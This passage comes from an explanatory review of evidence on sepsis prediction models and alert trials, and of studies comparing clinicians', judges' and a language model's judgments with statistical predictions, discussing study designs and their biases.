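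The choice of outcome also favoured version 2. Wong and colleagues judged both versions by Sepsis-3, which Epic had used to train version 2 but not version 1. Version 1 may have done worse partly because it was predicting which patients would have a sepsis billing code. But this is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because version 2 also had high AUROCs at Mass General Brigham for the two definitions it hadn't been trained on.

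Staff at the four systems saw alerts from version 2 but not from version 1. As in Houston, live alerts may have made version 2 look better by prompting some of the cultures and antibiotics that count towards sepsis. Wong and colleagues think the effect was small, because the rate of sepsis did not change after the switch and the hospitals had already used alerts from version 1. The silent tests at Mass General Brigham and Tufts support this view, since version 2's stay-level AUROCs were in the same range without staff seeing alerts.

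### Patients missing from the tests

Epic advises hospitals to ignore first-hour scores for patients who do not yet have a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, because those scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, 20% at MetroHealth, 15% in Oregon and 10% at Emory.

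Counting the excluded patients as missed would lower version 2's sensitivity from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. These patients may not be the ones who most needed an alert. The definition requires cultures and antibiotics, so staff had probably suspected infection in many of them almost at once. The study therefore left out many of the cases in which clinicians were most clearly ahead of the model.

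The label also leaves out patients with sepsis whom nobody treated for it. An alert for one of these patients counts as false, even though a warning could matter most for them. Wong and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study, and it applies equally to the studies at Mass General Brigham and Tufts.

Sepsis-3 may also set onset too late to be a good target. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read accounts of eight real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics, which was on average 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8). Version 2's median warning time was 3.4 hours at Mass General Brigham and 2 hours at Tufts, so many of its correct alerts could come after clinicians would want to start treatment. However, eight cases are a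 small sample, and deciding from a written account is easier than deciding on a crowded ward.

The survey measured when clinicians would treat, not how well they could identify patients with sepsis. The Minneapolis physicians did estimate who had sepsis, with an AUROC of 0.90 among critically ill patients. Version 2 had an AUROC of 0.74 among patients whom Mass General Brigham triaged as needing immediate care. The hospitals and definitions of sepsis differed, and the outcome measure used in Minneapolis favoured doctors, so these figures cannot show whether doctors or the model are more accurate.

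### Use of both versions in 2025

The number of organizations using version 2 rose from 78 in May 2025 to 95 in August, according to figures Epic gave the two research teams. Those 95 organizations had 731 hospitals. Version 1 was still more widely used, by more than 100 organizations.

Retraining may have slowed the move to version 2. A hospital has to match dozens of inputs to its own records, assemble a large set of past encounters, choose a new threshold and test the result, whereas version 1 came with its weights already set. Dutta and colleagues suggest that hospitals could improve their predictions by moving to version 2, but at the time of the study the researchers had not yet decided whether to use it for alerts in their own hospitals.

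## Trials and field studies of sepsis alerts

An alert can help patients even if it is less accurate than a doctor, because the software checks every record all day, while a doctor sees each patient for only a few minutes at a time. In a randomized trial in Cleveland, patients got antibiotics sooner when staff could see alerts from the first version of Epic's model. Several less rigorous studies of alerts elsewhere found no such gain. A much larger trial in Saudi Arabia linked a simple bedside score to fewer deaths, but only after statistical adjustment. The best-known results for two machine-learning systems, TREWS and COMPOSER, come from nonrandomized studies.

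A more accurate sepsis alert does not always help more patients. Suppose 50 patients in an emergency department have sepsis, and an alert flags 30 of them. If 15 of the 30 are already on antibiotics and staff act on the alert for 10 of the others, at most 10 patients benefit. A model that flagged 40 of the 50 would be more accurate, but if 35 of those were already on antibiotics, it could help at most five.

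### The randomized trial at MetroHealth

MetroHealth, the Cleveland safety-net hospital that later took part in the four-system test of version 2, ran version 1 silently for nine months before showing it to staff. *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, 2021), a talk by the doctor who led the project, reports the results. At a threshold of 5, the score had a sensitivity of 89.5% and a specificity of 68.4% for predicting which patients with suspected infection would die or spend three days in intensive care. These figures are not comparable with Michigan's, which are for predicting sepsis itself. The alert came before antibiotics in 53.6% of cases, so in nearly half it could not have sped up the first dose.

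Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) randomized patients because they did not know whether the sepsis alert would help and worried that it might annoy or exhaust staff. Their paper, *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, reports the results for 598 adults who triggered an alert between August and December 2019. The last digit of a patient's internal ID number determined the group. For 285 patients, the system displayed a flag on the screen that lists everyone in the emergency department and notified the department's pharmacist. For the other 313, it recorded the alert without showing it to anyone.

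| Outcome | Alert shown | Alert hidden | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours | 0.039 |
| Median time from alert to antibiotic order | 0.6 hours | 1.4 hours | 0.043 |
| Median time from order to first dose | 0.4 hours | 0.7 hours | 0.001 |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, of 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 | 0.011 |
| Death within 28 days | 6.0% | 9.9% | 0.077 |
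| Return to hospital or emergency department within 28 days | 24.6% | 30.7% | 0.096 |

Patients whose alert was visible got antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. Antibiotic use (68% and 70%) and fluid use were about the same in both groups, so the alert seems to have sped up treatment without increasing it. The gain was larger among the 341 patients whose score reached the threshold first, with a median time to antibiotics of 2.7 hours when the alert was visible and 3.6 hours when it was not.

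The alert's effect on survival is uncertain. Within 28 days, 17 patients died in the alert group and 31 in the comparison group, and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 8 fewer deaths per 100 patients with the alert to slightly more. The difference in days alive and out of hospital is less likely to be due to chance, but faster antibiotics may not explain it, because the correlation between time to antibiotics and those days was only −0.18, or about 3% of the variation.

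The pharmacist may have mattered as much as the score. The time between a doctor ordering the drug and a nurse giving it fell from 0.7 to 0.4 hours. A pharmacist who knows that a patient may have sepsis can have the drug ready and can also prompt a doctor who has not ordered it. Tarabichi credits the pharmacists with speeding up both ordering and delivery. But the trial compared flagging the patient and notifying a pharmacist with doing neither, so it cannot separate their effects. Notifying a pharmacist about every patient who met a simple checklist might have worked too.

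The same staff also treated both groups. Once doctors were used to seeing flags, they may have been reassured by a missing flag and been slower with patients whose alerts were hidden, which would exaggerate the benefit of the alerts. The CONCERN trial reduced this problem by randomizing whole wards.

Michigan's finding that version 1 added little is compatible with this result. Tarabichi argues that the most important difference is that earlier studies tested the model alone, while his trial tested how it added to the care staff gave. MetroHealth also used the alert only in the emergency department, had agreed on a standard response to sepsis, and had trained its staff before the trial. A hospital that only switched on the same software might not get the same result.

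### Other studies of time to antibiotics

Daniel Burgin, a resident at Louisiana State University, and his colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion about version 1. According to Healio's *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics* (2022), they reviewed the records of 226 patients who came to one emergency department between February and June 2019 with at least two SIRS signs. A score of 6 triggered a prompt that offered doctors a prepared set of orders, including antibiotics.

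Patients who reached a score of 6 got antibiotics sooner, a median of 136 minutes after triage compared with 186 for the rest. But high-scoring patients were probably sicker, and doctors would have treated them faster anyway. The researchers concluded that the model had not helped, because many alerts came after the doctor had ordered antibiotics. Among the 21 patients who met the Sepsis-3 definition, the median antibiotic order came five minutes before the score reached 6. Some patients with sepsis never triggered an alert.

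The study is good evidence that the alert often came late, but it had no comparison group of similar patients without alerts, so it cannot rule out a benefit for patients whose alert came first. The Hospitalist (2022) reports that Cytovale, a company that makes sepsis diagnostics, partly funded the work.

In a larger study summarized by Physician's Weekly, nine hospitals introduced an Epic sepsis tool together with staff education and standard order sets, while six others served as a comparison group. A difference-in-differences analysis compared the changes over time in the two groups, to remove any improvement that would have happened everywhere. Across 6,926 patients, completion of the SEP-1 bundle, a required set of sepsis tests and treatments, did not improve significantly more in the nine hospitals. The share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour did not rise more in those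 hospitals either.

Comparing patients by whether the alert or the antibiotic came first can be misleading. A conference poster, *Do Customized Electronic Health Records Based Sepsis Alerts Help Clinicians*, examined a hospital's own alert, which may have been more timely and accurate than Epic's. Patients whose alert came before antibiotics got them 0.9 hours later than the others, and the poster concludes that the alert did not speed up ordering. But the grouping makes this result likely even if the alert has no effect. An alert has much more time to come first when a doctor orders antibiotics after four hours than when she orders them after ten minutes, so patients with late antibiotics collect in the "alert first" group.

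Results from Thailand are also mixed. *The Ramathibodi early warning score as a sepsis screening tool* (Suttapanit, Dangprasert and colleagues, 2022) compared patients treated before and after a Bangkok hospital switched to a simple early warning score, and found that the switch did not bring antibiotics sooner. The 2025 review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports a better result from a randomized trial of a machine-learning alert. With the alert, 68% of patients with sepsis got antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care. By three hours the gap had narrowed to 5.5 percentage points, so some of the patients who got antibiotics earlier would have received them soon anyway.

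### A simple score on Saudi wards

The largest of these randomized trials tested alerts based on qSOFA, a score that a nurse can work out at the bedside. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues ran the trial on wards in five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. An alert went off when a patient had at least two of the three qSOFA signs within 12 hours. It guided nurses and doctors through an assessment that could include a lactate test, cultures, fluids and antibiotics.

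The trial had a stepped-wedge design, which Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2021) describe in *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*. Every ward began with the alerts hidden. Wards then switched to visible alerts one group at a time, in random order, until all had switched. This design suits a hospital that intends to introduce the system everywhere, but it means most of the data with visible alerts come from later months.

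Critical Care Reviews, a site that appraises intensive care trials, gives the results for 60,055 patients on 43 wards:

| Outcome | Alerts shown | Alerts hidden | Adjusted difference with alerts shown (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | Risk 15% lower (7% to 23% lower) |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | Risk 14% lower (6% to 22% lower) |
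| Emergency call for cardiac or respiratory arrest | 1.0% | 0.6% | Odds 24% higher (2% to 50% higher) |
| New dialysis or similar kidney treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | Odds 20% higher (11% to 31% higher) |
| New *Clostridioides difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | Odds 30% higher (3% to 65% higher) |

In the study covered by HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024), almost the same share of patients died with and without visible alerts. The 15% reduction in mortality appears only after adjustment, and the headline omits this qualification.

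Adjusting the death rates makes sense because COVID-19 arrived during the trial, and 11.8% of patients with visible alerts had it on admission, compared with 5.2% of those with hidden alerts. More of the patients with visible alerts also had weakened immune systems. If patients were getting sicker on every ward, equal death rates could hide a real benefit. The adjusted analysis accounts for month and ward to detect any such benefit, so its result depends on how well the statistical model captured changes over time, which is hard to do in a pandemic.

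The changes in treatment also look small for such a large effect. The trial's estimate of one death avoided for every 206 patients screened implies about 143 fewer deaths among the 29,442 patients in the visible-alert group. Only 4,299 of those patients triggered an alert. Of these, 14.4% had intravenous fluids within 12 hours, compared with 6.8% of patients whose alerts were hidden, or about 330 more patients. By the same calculation, about 170 more had a lactate test and 370 more started new antibiotics at some point on the ward. These treatments alone seem unlikely to have prevented 143 deaths. Closer observation may have helped, but the adjustment may also have overstated the benefit.

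*C. difficile* is a bowel infection that often follows antibiotic treatment, so the extra cases could result from treating more people. The extra arrest calls and kidney treatments are harder to explain but may partly reflect the same sicker patients. New infections with multidrug-resistant bacteria were less common with visible alerts, which antibiotic overuse alone would not explain.

If the mortality result is right, a score with modest accuracy can save lives when it prompts someone to examine a patient. The Minneapolis doctors ranked patients far better than qSOFA did, but they were already at the bedside. Without a qSOFA alert, a patient on a ward at night may not be assessed until morning.

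*The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) describes the effects of sepsis screening on deaths, time to antibiotics and length of stay as uncertain, although international guidelines strongly recommend screening. The review covered randomized studies up to June 2024, six months before the Saudi results came out.

### TREWS and the patients whose alerts doctors confirmed

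TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, is a machine-learning alert from Johns Hopkins University. At one community hospital, it replaced a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient had two SIRS signs and one sign of organ dysfunction, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, an interview study with 20 of the hospital's clinicians. TREWS prompts clinicians to evaluate each alert and confirm or dismiss it.

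*Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) reports that clinicians evaluated 89% of alerts and confirmed 38% of those, or about 34% of all alerts. Among patients with sepsis, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had their first antibiotic order a median of 1.85 hours sooner than the others, after adjustment for severity of illness.

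A companion study of five hospitals by Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) looked at deaths among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours had an adjusted death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the others (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%.

All of these patients had an alert, so the study compares prompt confirmation with late or no confirmation, not TREWS with ordinary care. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 paper, points out that nobody randomized the clinicians' responses, so other differences between the patients may explain part of the result.

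An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose 1,000 patients have sepsis, and confirming an alert has no effect on anyone's survival. Of these, 600 have typical signs. Doctors confirm 80% of their alerts, and 10% of these patients die. The other 400 have confusing symptoms. Doctors confirm 40% of their alerts, and 20% of these patients die.

| | Alert confirmed promptly | Deaths | Alert not confirmed promptly | Deaths |
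|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical signs | 480 | 48 | 120 | 12 |
| Confusing symptoms | 160 | 32 | 240 | 48 |
| Total | 640 | 80 (12.5%) | 360 | 60 (16.7%) |

Patients with a confirmed alert have a death rate 4.2 percentage points lower, even though confirmation did not help them. Adjustment removes this difference only if the records show which patients had confusing symptoms. Short staffing could produce a similar difference, since a doctor too busy to open an alert for three hours is probably also slow to examine patients and check their results.

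Bias in the opposite direction could have hidden some of the benefit of prompt confirmation if the adjustment for severity was incomplete. Doctors tend to recognize sepsis fastest in the sickest patients, and in Minneapolis the patients they identified at once died more often than those they persistently missed. Randomly hiding some alerts, as MetroHealth did, would avoid guessing which bias was larger.

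### COMPOSER before and after its introduction

COMPOSER is a deep-learning model developed at the University of California San Diego and designed to withhold a prediction when a patient's data look unlike anything in its training data. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the alert went live in the university's two emergency departments with 1,152 from the 145 days after.

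The alert went to nurses, who open patients' charts more often than doctors do. Each nurse got fewer than two alerts a month on average. In about 55% of cases, nurses answered that they would notify a doctor immediately.

| Outcome | Before | Expected without the alert | With the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Sepsis bundle completed | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
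| Antibiotics on time | 82.8% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| Average change in SOFA over 72 hours | 3.71 | 3.71 | 3.56 |

The main result, 1.9 percentage points fewer deaths, is the difference between the last two columns. The expected rate comes from a time-series model that used earlier trends, seasons and patients' illnesses to predict the death rate without the alert. It predicted a rise of 1.1 points. The observed rate fell by only 0.8 points from the earlier period, which could easily be chance with 1,152 patients. More than half of the reported benefit therefore depends on the predicted rise, even though patients' average age, organ function and lactate were much the same in both periods.

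The improvement in bundle completion is more convincing than the fall in mortality, because the model predicted almost no change and completion rose at both sites. Mortality fell significantly at the safety-net hospital but did not change significantly at the other, which takes the most complex cases.

Boussina and colleagues suggest that the alert worked by getting nurses to call doctors, since patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse responded to the alert by choosing that option. But patients got antibiotics almost as early when the nurse answered that sepsis treatment or tests were already in progress, and in those cases staff learned nothing new from the alert. The difference in timing may mostly reflect nurses' ability to tell which patients had obvious sepsis.

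The researchers acknowledge that they had no comparison group from the same months and did not study patients who had an alert but no sepsis. Those patients could have received unnecessary antibiotics. The follow-up lasted less than five months, which was too short to show whether nurses kept responding once the alert was no longer new.

### Sepsis Watch outside its home hospital

Most research on sepsis models assesses just their accuracy. Only three of the 11 studies in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* measured what happened when staff used a model: the Thai trial and the studies of TREWS and COMPOSER.

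Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning model that Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built for its emergency department, has unusually good evidence of accuracy outside Duke. It updates each patient's risk every hour and checks every five minutes whether any patient already meets the criteria for sepsis. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes a 2025 validation in which Valan and colleagues tested the model on 205,005 encounters in four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system. A 2026 review, *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, reports that the model performed strongly across the different health systems and that such results remain uncommon.

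Sepsis Watch is almost the reverse of Epic's first version, whose accuracy varied widely between hospitals but which sped up treatment in one randomized trial. The evidence that Sepsis Watch improves care is weaker. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* credits the system with better completion of the sepsis bundle at Duke, but the percentages the paper gives are from before the system was introduced. In January 2024, Boussina and colleagues knew of no published results on whether Sepsis Watch had improved patients' outcomes. The Summa validation tested only accuracy.

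## Decisions in which overriding the prediction did not help

Emergency physicians in Minneapolis ranked patients by their risk of sepsis better than four screening tools and a regression model did. Elsewhere, people who departed from a statistical prediction often made worse decisions than the prediction alone would have produced. Doctors tested patients who were unlikely to be having a heart attack and left others at high risk untested. In one US city, an estimated 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. The evidence on doctors treating internal bleeding is less clear. They seem to have used information that the standard score leaves out, but they also admitted many patients who could have gone home. Trials of language models for diagnosis, most of which used written cases, have had mixed results.

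In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies and found that simple formulas nearly always predicted at least as well as trained clinicians. In a 2000 meta-analysis of 136 comparisons from medicine and psychology, William Grove and colleagues found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and that clinicians were substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, so extra information does not always help them. But these averages are a poor guide to any single task. Schriger's team found 21 comparisons in emergency medicine, and the decision aid outperformed physicians in only two of them.

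### Testing for heart attack

Emergency doctors have to decide whether to test patients with chest pain or breathlessness for a heart attack. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2023) trained a model to predict each patient's probability of a heart attack and looked for cases in which doctors' testing decisions departed from its predictions. The doctors had not seen the predictions, so they were not strictly overriding them, but the study examines whether they would have done better to follow them.

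A test result exists only for patients whom a doctor chose to test. Suppose the model gives two men the same 20% risk, and the doctor tests one and sends the other home. If the first man has a blocked artery, the second may still have been fine. Perhaps his pain came on only when the doctor pressed his ribs, which the model's data would not include. Judging the doctor by the tested patients alone would miss this possible reason for sending him home.

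Missing test results do not affect the finding on overtesting, because it concerns only patients who were tested. Those with a low predicted risk did not benefit from the test. To study undertesting, Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at what later happened to untested patients. Those with a high predicted risk suffered serious harm, including deaths.

Later harm to an untested patient does not prove that a test would have helped. A doctor might decide against testing a frail woman of 90 because she could not survive the operation that a positive result would lead to, and she might die soon afterwards anyway. The researchers therefore also used a natural experiment. Doctors test more patients on some shifts than on others, and patients do not choose their shift. Suppose 1,000 high-risk patients arrive on shifts when doctors test half of them, and another 1,000 arrive on shifts when doctors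 test 30%. If 60 of the first group and 70 of the second die, the 200 extra tests probably prevented about ten deaths. If doctors on the second set of shifts had left out only patients who could not benefit, the death rates would have been the same. The real comparison between shifts supported both findings.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer conclude that doctors made systematic errors of judgment. Their evidence suggests that doctors used too simple a model of risk and gave too much weight to typical signs such as chest pain, which would make it easy to overlook a patient whose heart attack causes only nausea and tiredness. Payment for each test could explain why doctors ordered too many, but it less easily explains why the same doctors also left high-risk patients untested.

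This does not contradict the Minneapolis result, because nobody asked these doctors for a probability, and a decision to test also depends on things other than risk, such as what the patient wants. The natural experiment partly addresses this problem by measuring whether more testing improved patients' health.

### How often bail judges did worse than an algorithm

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied these decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city, where judges saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it for any reason. The algorithm added up points for factors such as age, criminal record and current charges, and recommended detention for the riskiest 16% of cases. Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges handled the 37,855 cases in the study.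 They released 54% of the defendants the algorithm recommended detaining, and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

Bail is a useful setting for studying overrides because judges have one legal aim, which is to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low. Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. A doctor might override a score to pursue some other goal, which a bail judge isn't allowed to do.

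A strict judge will usually have less misconduct among the people she releases simply because she releases fewer of them. To separate skill from strictness, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

For example, at a release rate of just over 80%, the algorithm would have had an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8%. A judge who released the same share of defendants and had a misconduct rate of 17% would be 3.2 percentage points worse than the algorithm.

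Estimating the algorithm's rate raises the same problem as the heart attack study. If the algorithm would have released a man whom the judge jailed, nobody knows whether he would have turned up in court. Angelova and colleagues used the fact that the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within a shift, so every judge saw similar defendants. They took these steps:

1. Choose a cut-off on the risk score and keep only the defendants at or below it.
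2. Plot each judge's misconduct rate among those defendants against the share that the judge released.
3. Draw a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%, where no outcomes would be missing.
4. Repeat this for other cut-offs, to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

The extension in step 3 is usually short, because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score.

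By this method, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error 6.1 percentage points). On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, but that figure is much less certain (standard error 14.1 points). The 2023 study was a working paper without peer review. Angelova and colleagues give the same 90% in their abstract for the *Review of Economic Studies*.

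The comparison with random release depends heavily on the extended line. Among the 83% of defendants who were free before trial, the misconduct rate was 15.9%. If the judges had released everyone, the estimated rate would have been 14.7%. Together, these figures imply that the rate would have been about 9% among those jailed, which would mean that the judges had on average jailed the safer defendants. But the 14.7% has a standard error of one point, and if it were one point lower or higher, the 9% would become about 3% or 15%. The claim that most judges did worse than the algorithm is better supported. It held when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones, and when they weighted offences by their cost to society.

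The algorithm was also a fairly weak benchmark. An estimated 95% of judges did worse than a more complex tree-based model trained on the same information.

### What set the better judges apart

The remaining 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify them reliably, so Angelova and colleagues called a judge "high-skill" if the probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 0.9, and "low-skill" otherwise. The high-skill group is not the same as the 10%, and some of its members may have done worse than the algorithm. The high-skill group's overall misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, and the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above it. The ranking was not just luck, since judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half.

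Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar scores and records. The two groups also had similar years of experience and political affiliations. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, and no other background made a significant difference.

The researchers think the groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm leaves out. They found several differences consistent with this:

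- Low-skill judges were less likely to release defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact was a strong predictor of misconduct.
- They were more likely than high-skill judges to release defendants whose file noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a witness, although these factors did predict misconduct.
- They set monetary bail more often, while high-skill judges more often required supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems.
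- After a hearing in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, low-skill judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer people over the next four shifts. High-skill judges hardly changed.

In a survey, low-skill judges also gave much more importance than high-skill judges to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, substance abuse and money.

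These differences explain little of the gap in results. Angelova and colleagues modeled each group's habits using everything they could code from the case reports. The low-skill group's habits accounted for only 1.0 of its 3.5 points. The rest came from decisions that departed from the judges' usual pattern, which looks more like inconsistency than a mistaken rule. The model also explained almost none of the high-skill group's advantage, so it remains unclear what those judges had noticed.

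The bail judges had much less information than a doctor at the bedside. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing took place by video and lasted less than five minutes, and the judges typically asked the defendant no questions. Their overrides are more like those of a doctor reading a chart in another building than like the judgments of the Minneapolis physicians.

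However, two medical studies that Angelova and colleagues cite had similar results. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) found that most departures from treatment guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, were not justified by how much the patients stood to benefit. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that giving radiologists an algorithm's predictions made correct decisions more likely on average only when the radiologists also had information about the patient's background.

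Pressuring people to follow an algorithm may not help either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing reelection were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but misconduct hardly changed. The shift was brief and affected only high-risk cases, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

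### A test of whether experts add information

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, use a simple model to show how an expert who predicts less accurately than an algorithm can still add information to it. Suppose an outcome Y depends on a recorded quantity X and an unrecorded one U:

Y = X + U + noise

An algorithm that has only X predicts X. An expert can observe both, but judges crudely and notes only whether each is high or low:

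expert's prediction = sign(X) + sign(U) + noise

The algorithm can easily be more accurate than the expert, because the expert ignores most of the detail in X. But the expert's prediction still contains information about U that no algorithm restricted to X could supply, and comparing the two accuracies would not reveal this.

Alur and colleagues devised a test that does. It asks whether the expert's decisions still track the outcome among patients who look identical in the recorded data. In symbols, with Ŷ for the expert's decision, the hypothesis they try to reject is:

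Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

This means that once X is known, the decision carries no further information about the outcome. To test this, the researchers pair patients who have the same recorded data and count the experts' errors. Then they toss a coin for each pair, swap the two decisions if it lands heads, and count the errors again. They repeat this many times. If the swapped decisions almost never have as few errors as the real ones, the experts must have been using something outside X.

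An invented example has five pairs of patients with internal bleeding. An error means admitting a patient who recovers without treatment, or sending home one who needs it.

| Pair | First patient | Second patient | Errors as decided | Errors if swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Admitted, needed treatment | Sent home, recovered | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | Admitted, needed treatment | Sent home, recovered | 0 | 2 |
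| 3 | Admitted, needed treatment | Sent home, recovered | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | Admitted, needed treatment | Admitted, recovered | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Admitted, recovered | Sent home, recovered | 1 | 1 |

The doctors made two errors. Swapping makes no difference in pair 4, where both patients had the same decision, or in pair 5, where both had the same outcome. The coin flips for pairs 1 to 3 give eight equally likely combinations, and only the one with no swaps has as few as two errors. Chance alone would therefore produce a result this good one time in eight, so the result is weak evidence of expertise. With ten pairs like the first three, the probability would be one in 1,024.

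### Doctors and the bleeding score

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. The score was the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which runs from 0 to 23 and uses nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. Under clinical guidelines, a patient who scores 0 or 1 can safely be sent home. About 42% of the patients had a bad outcome, meaning they needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and were readmitted within 30 days.

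| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual choices | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 99% | 19% | 53% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% | 66% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

Alur and colleagues call the score arguably more accurate than the doctors, but this depends on how much worse it is to send home a patient who needs care than to admit one who doesn't. A cut-off of 7 gives the most correct decisions but would send home more than a quarter of the patients with a bad outcome, which no hospital would accept. At a cut-off of 0, the score matched the doctors' sensitivity but had slightly worse specificity. The score competes best with the doctors at a cut-off of 1, where, for every 1,000 patients, it would send home about 52 more who could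 safely go and about four more who could not.

The swap test gave strong evidence that the doctors were using information beyond the nine facts. In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine, swapping the two patients' decisions changed the number of errors in only 44 pairs. In 42 of those, the swap added errors, so the doctors had admitted the right patient. A split this uneven would almost never happen by chance. The doctors may have considered whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but are not part of the score.

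A score with more inputs might capture some of this. The test shows only that no algorithm limited to those nine facts could fully replace the doctors' choices. Judging by the 44 pairs, the extra information could seldom have changed the result. In most of the other pairs, the doctors probably admitted both patients, since they admitted 86% of patients overall.

The doctors' decisions may also have affected the outcomes. A patient in a hospital bed can have an urgent procedure more easily than one at home, and the procedure would make the admission look correct. Alur and colleagues point out that a specialist usually decided on the procedure, and that readmissions would reveal some of the patients whom doctors wrongly sent home. These facts reduce the problem, but they acknowledge that their test does not account for decisions that change the outcome. The same problem arose with nurses' worry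 about ward patients.

These doctors could distinguish between some patients with the same score, but they admitted patients so freely that this skill affected few people. A hospital might do better by sending home patients with a score of 0 or 1 unless the doctor has a specific reason to keep them. Alur and colleagues did not test such a rule.

### Language models and written cases

A language model, unlike a risk score, can suggest diagnoses and explain them in words. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial of whether this helps doctors. In late 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 50 US physicians to work with or without GPT-4, an OpenAI model that much stronger ones have since replaced. Both groups could use their usual references. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients.

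Graders who did not know which group a physician was in gave points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone, given instructions that the researchers had refined, had a median score of 92%.

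The trial did not establish that the doctors ignored good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, notes that nobody tested the proposed explanations, which include poor instructions to the model and doctors holding on to their first impressions. The review adds that the result rules out a large benefit from GPT-4 but not a modest one. The 92% is a share of points, not of correct diagnoses. The marking rewarded complete written answers, which a language model produces easily but a doctor with an hour for six cases may not.

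Written cases also remove much of a doctor's advantage. Someone else has questioned and examined the patient and chosen which facts to include, so the doctor cannot ask another question or notice that the patient looks worse than described. Goh and colleagues used plain descriptions, such as a "purple, red, lacy rash", in place of some specialist terms that would have given away the diagnosis. They warn against using the result to justify diagnosis by a language model without a doctor.

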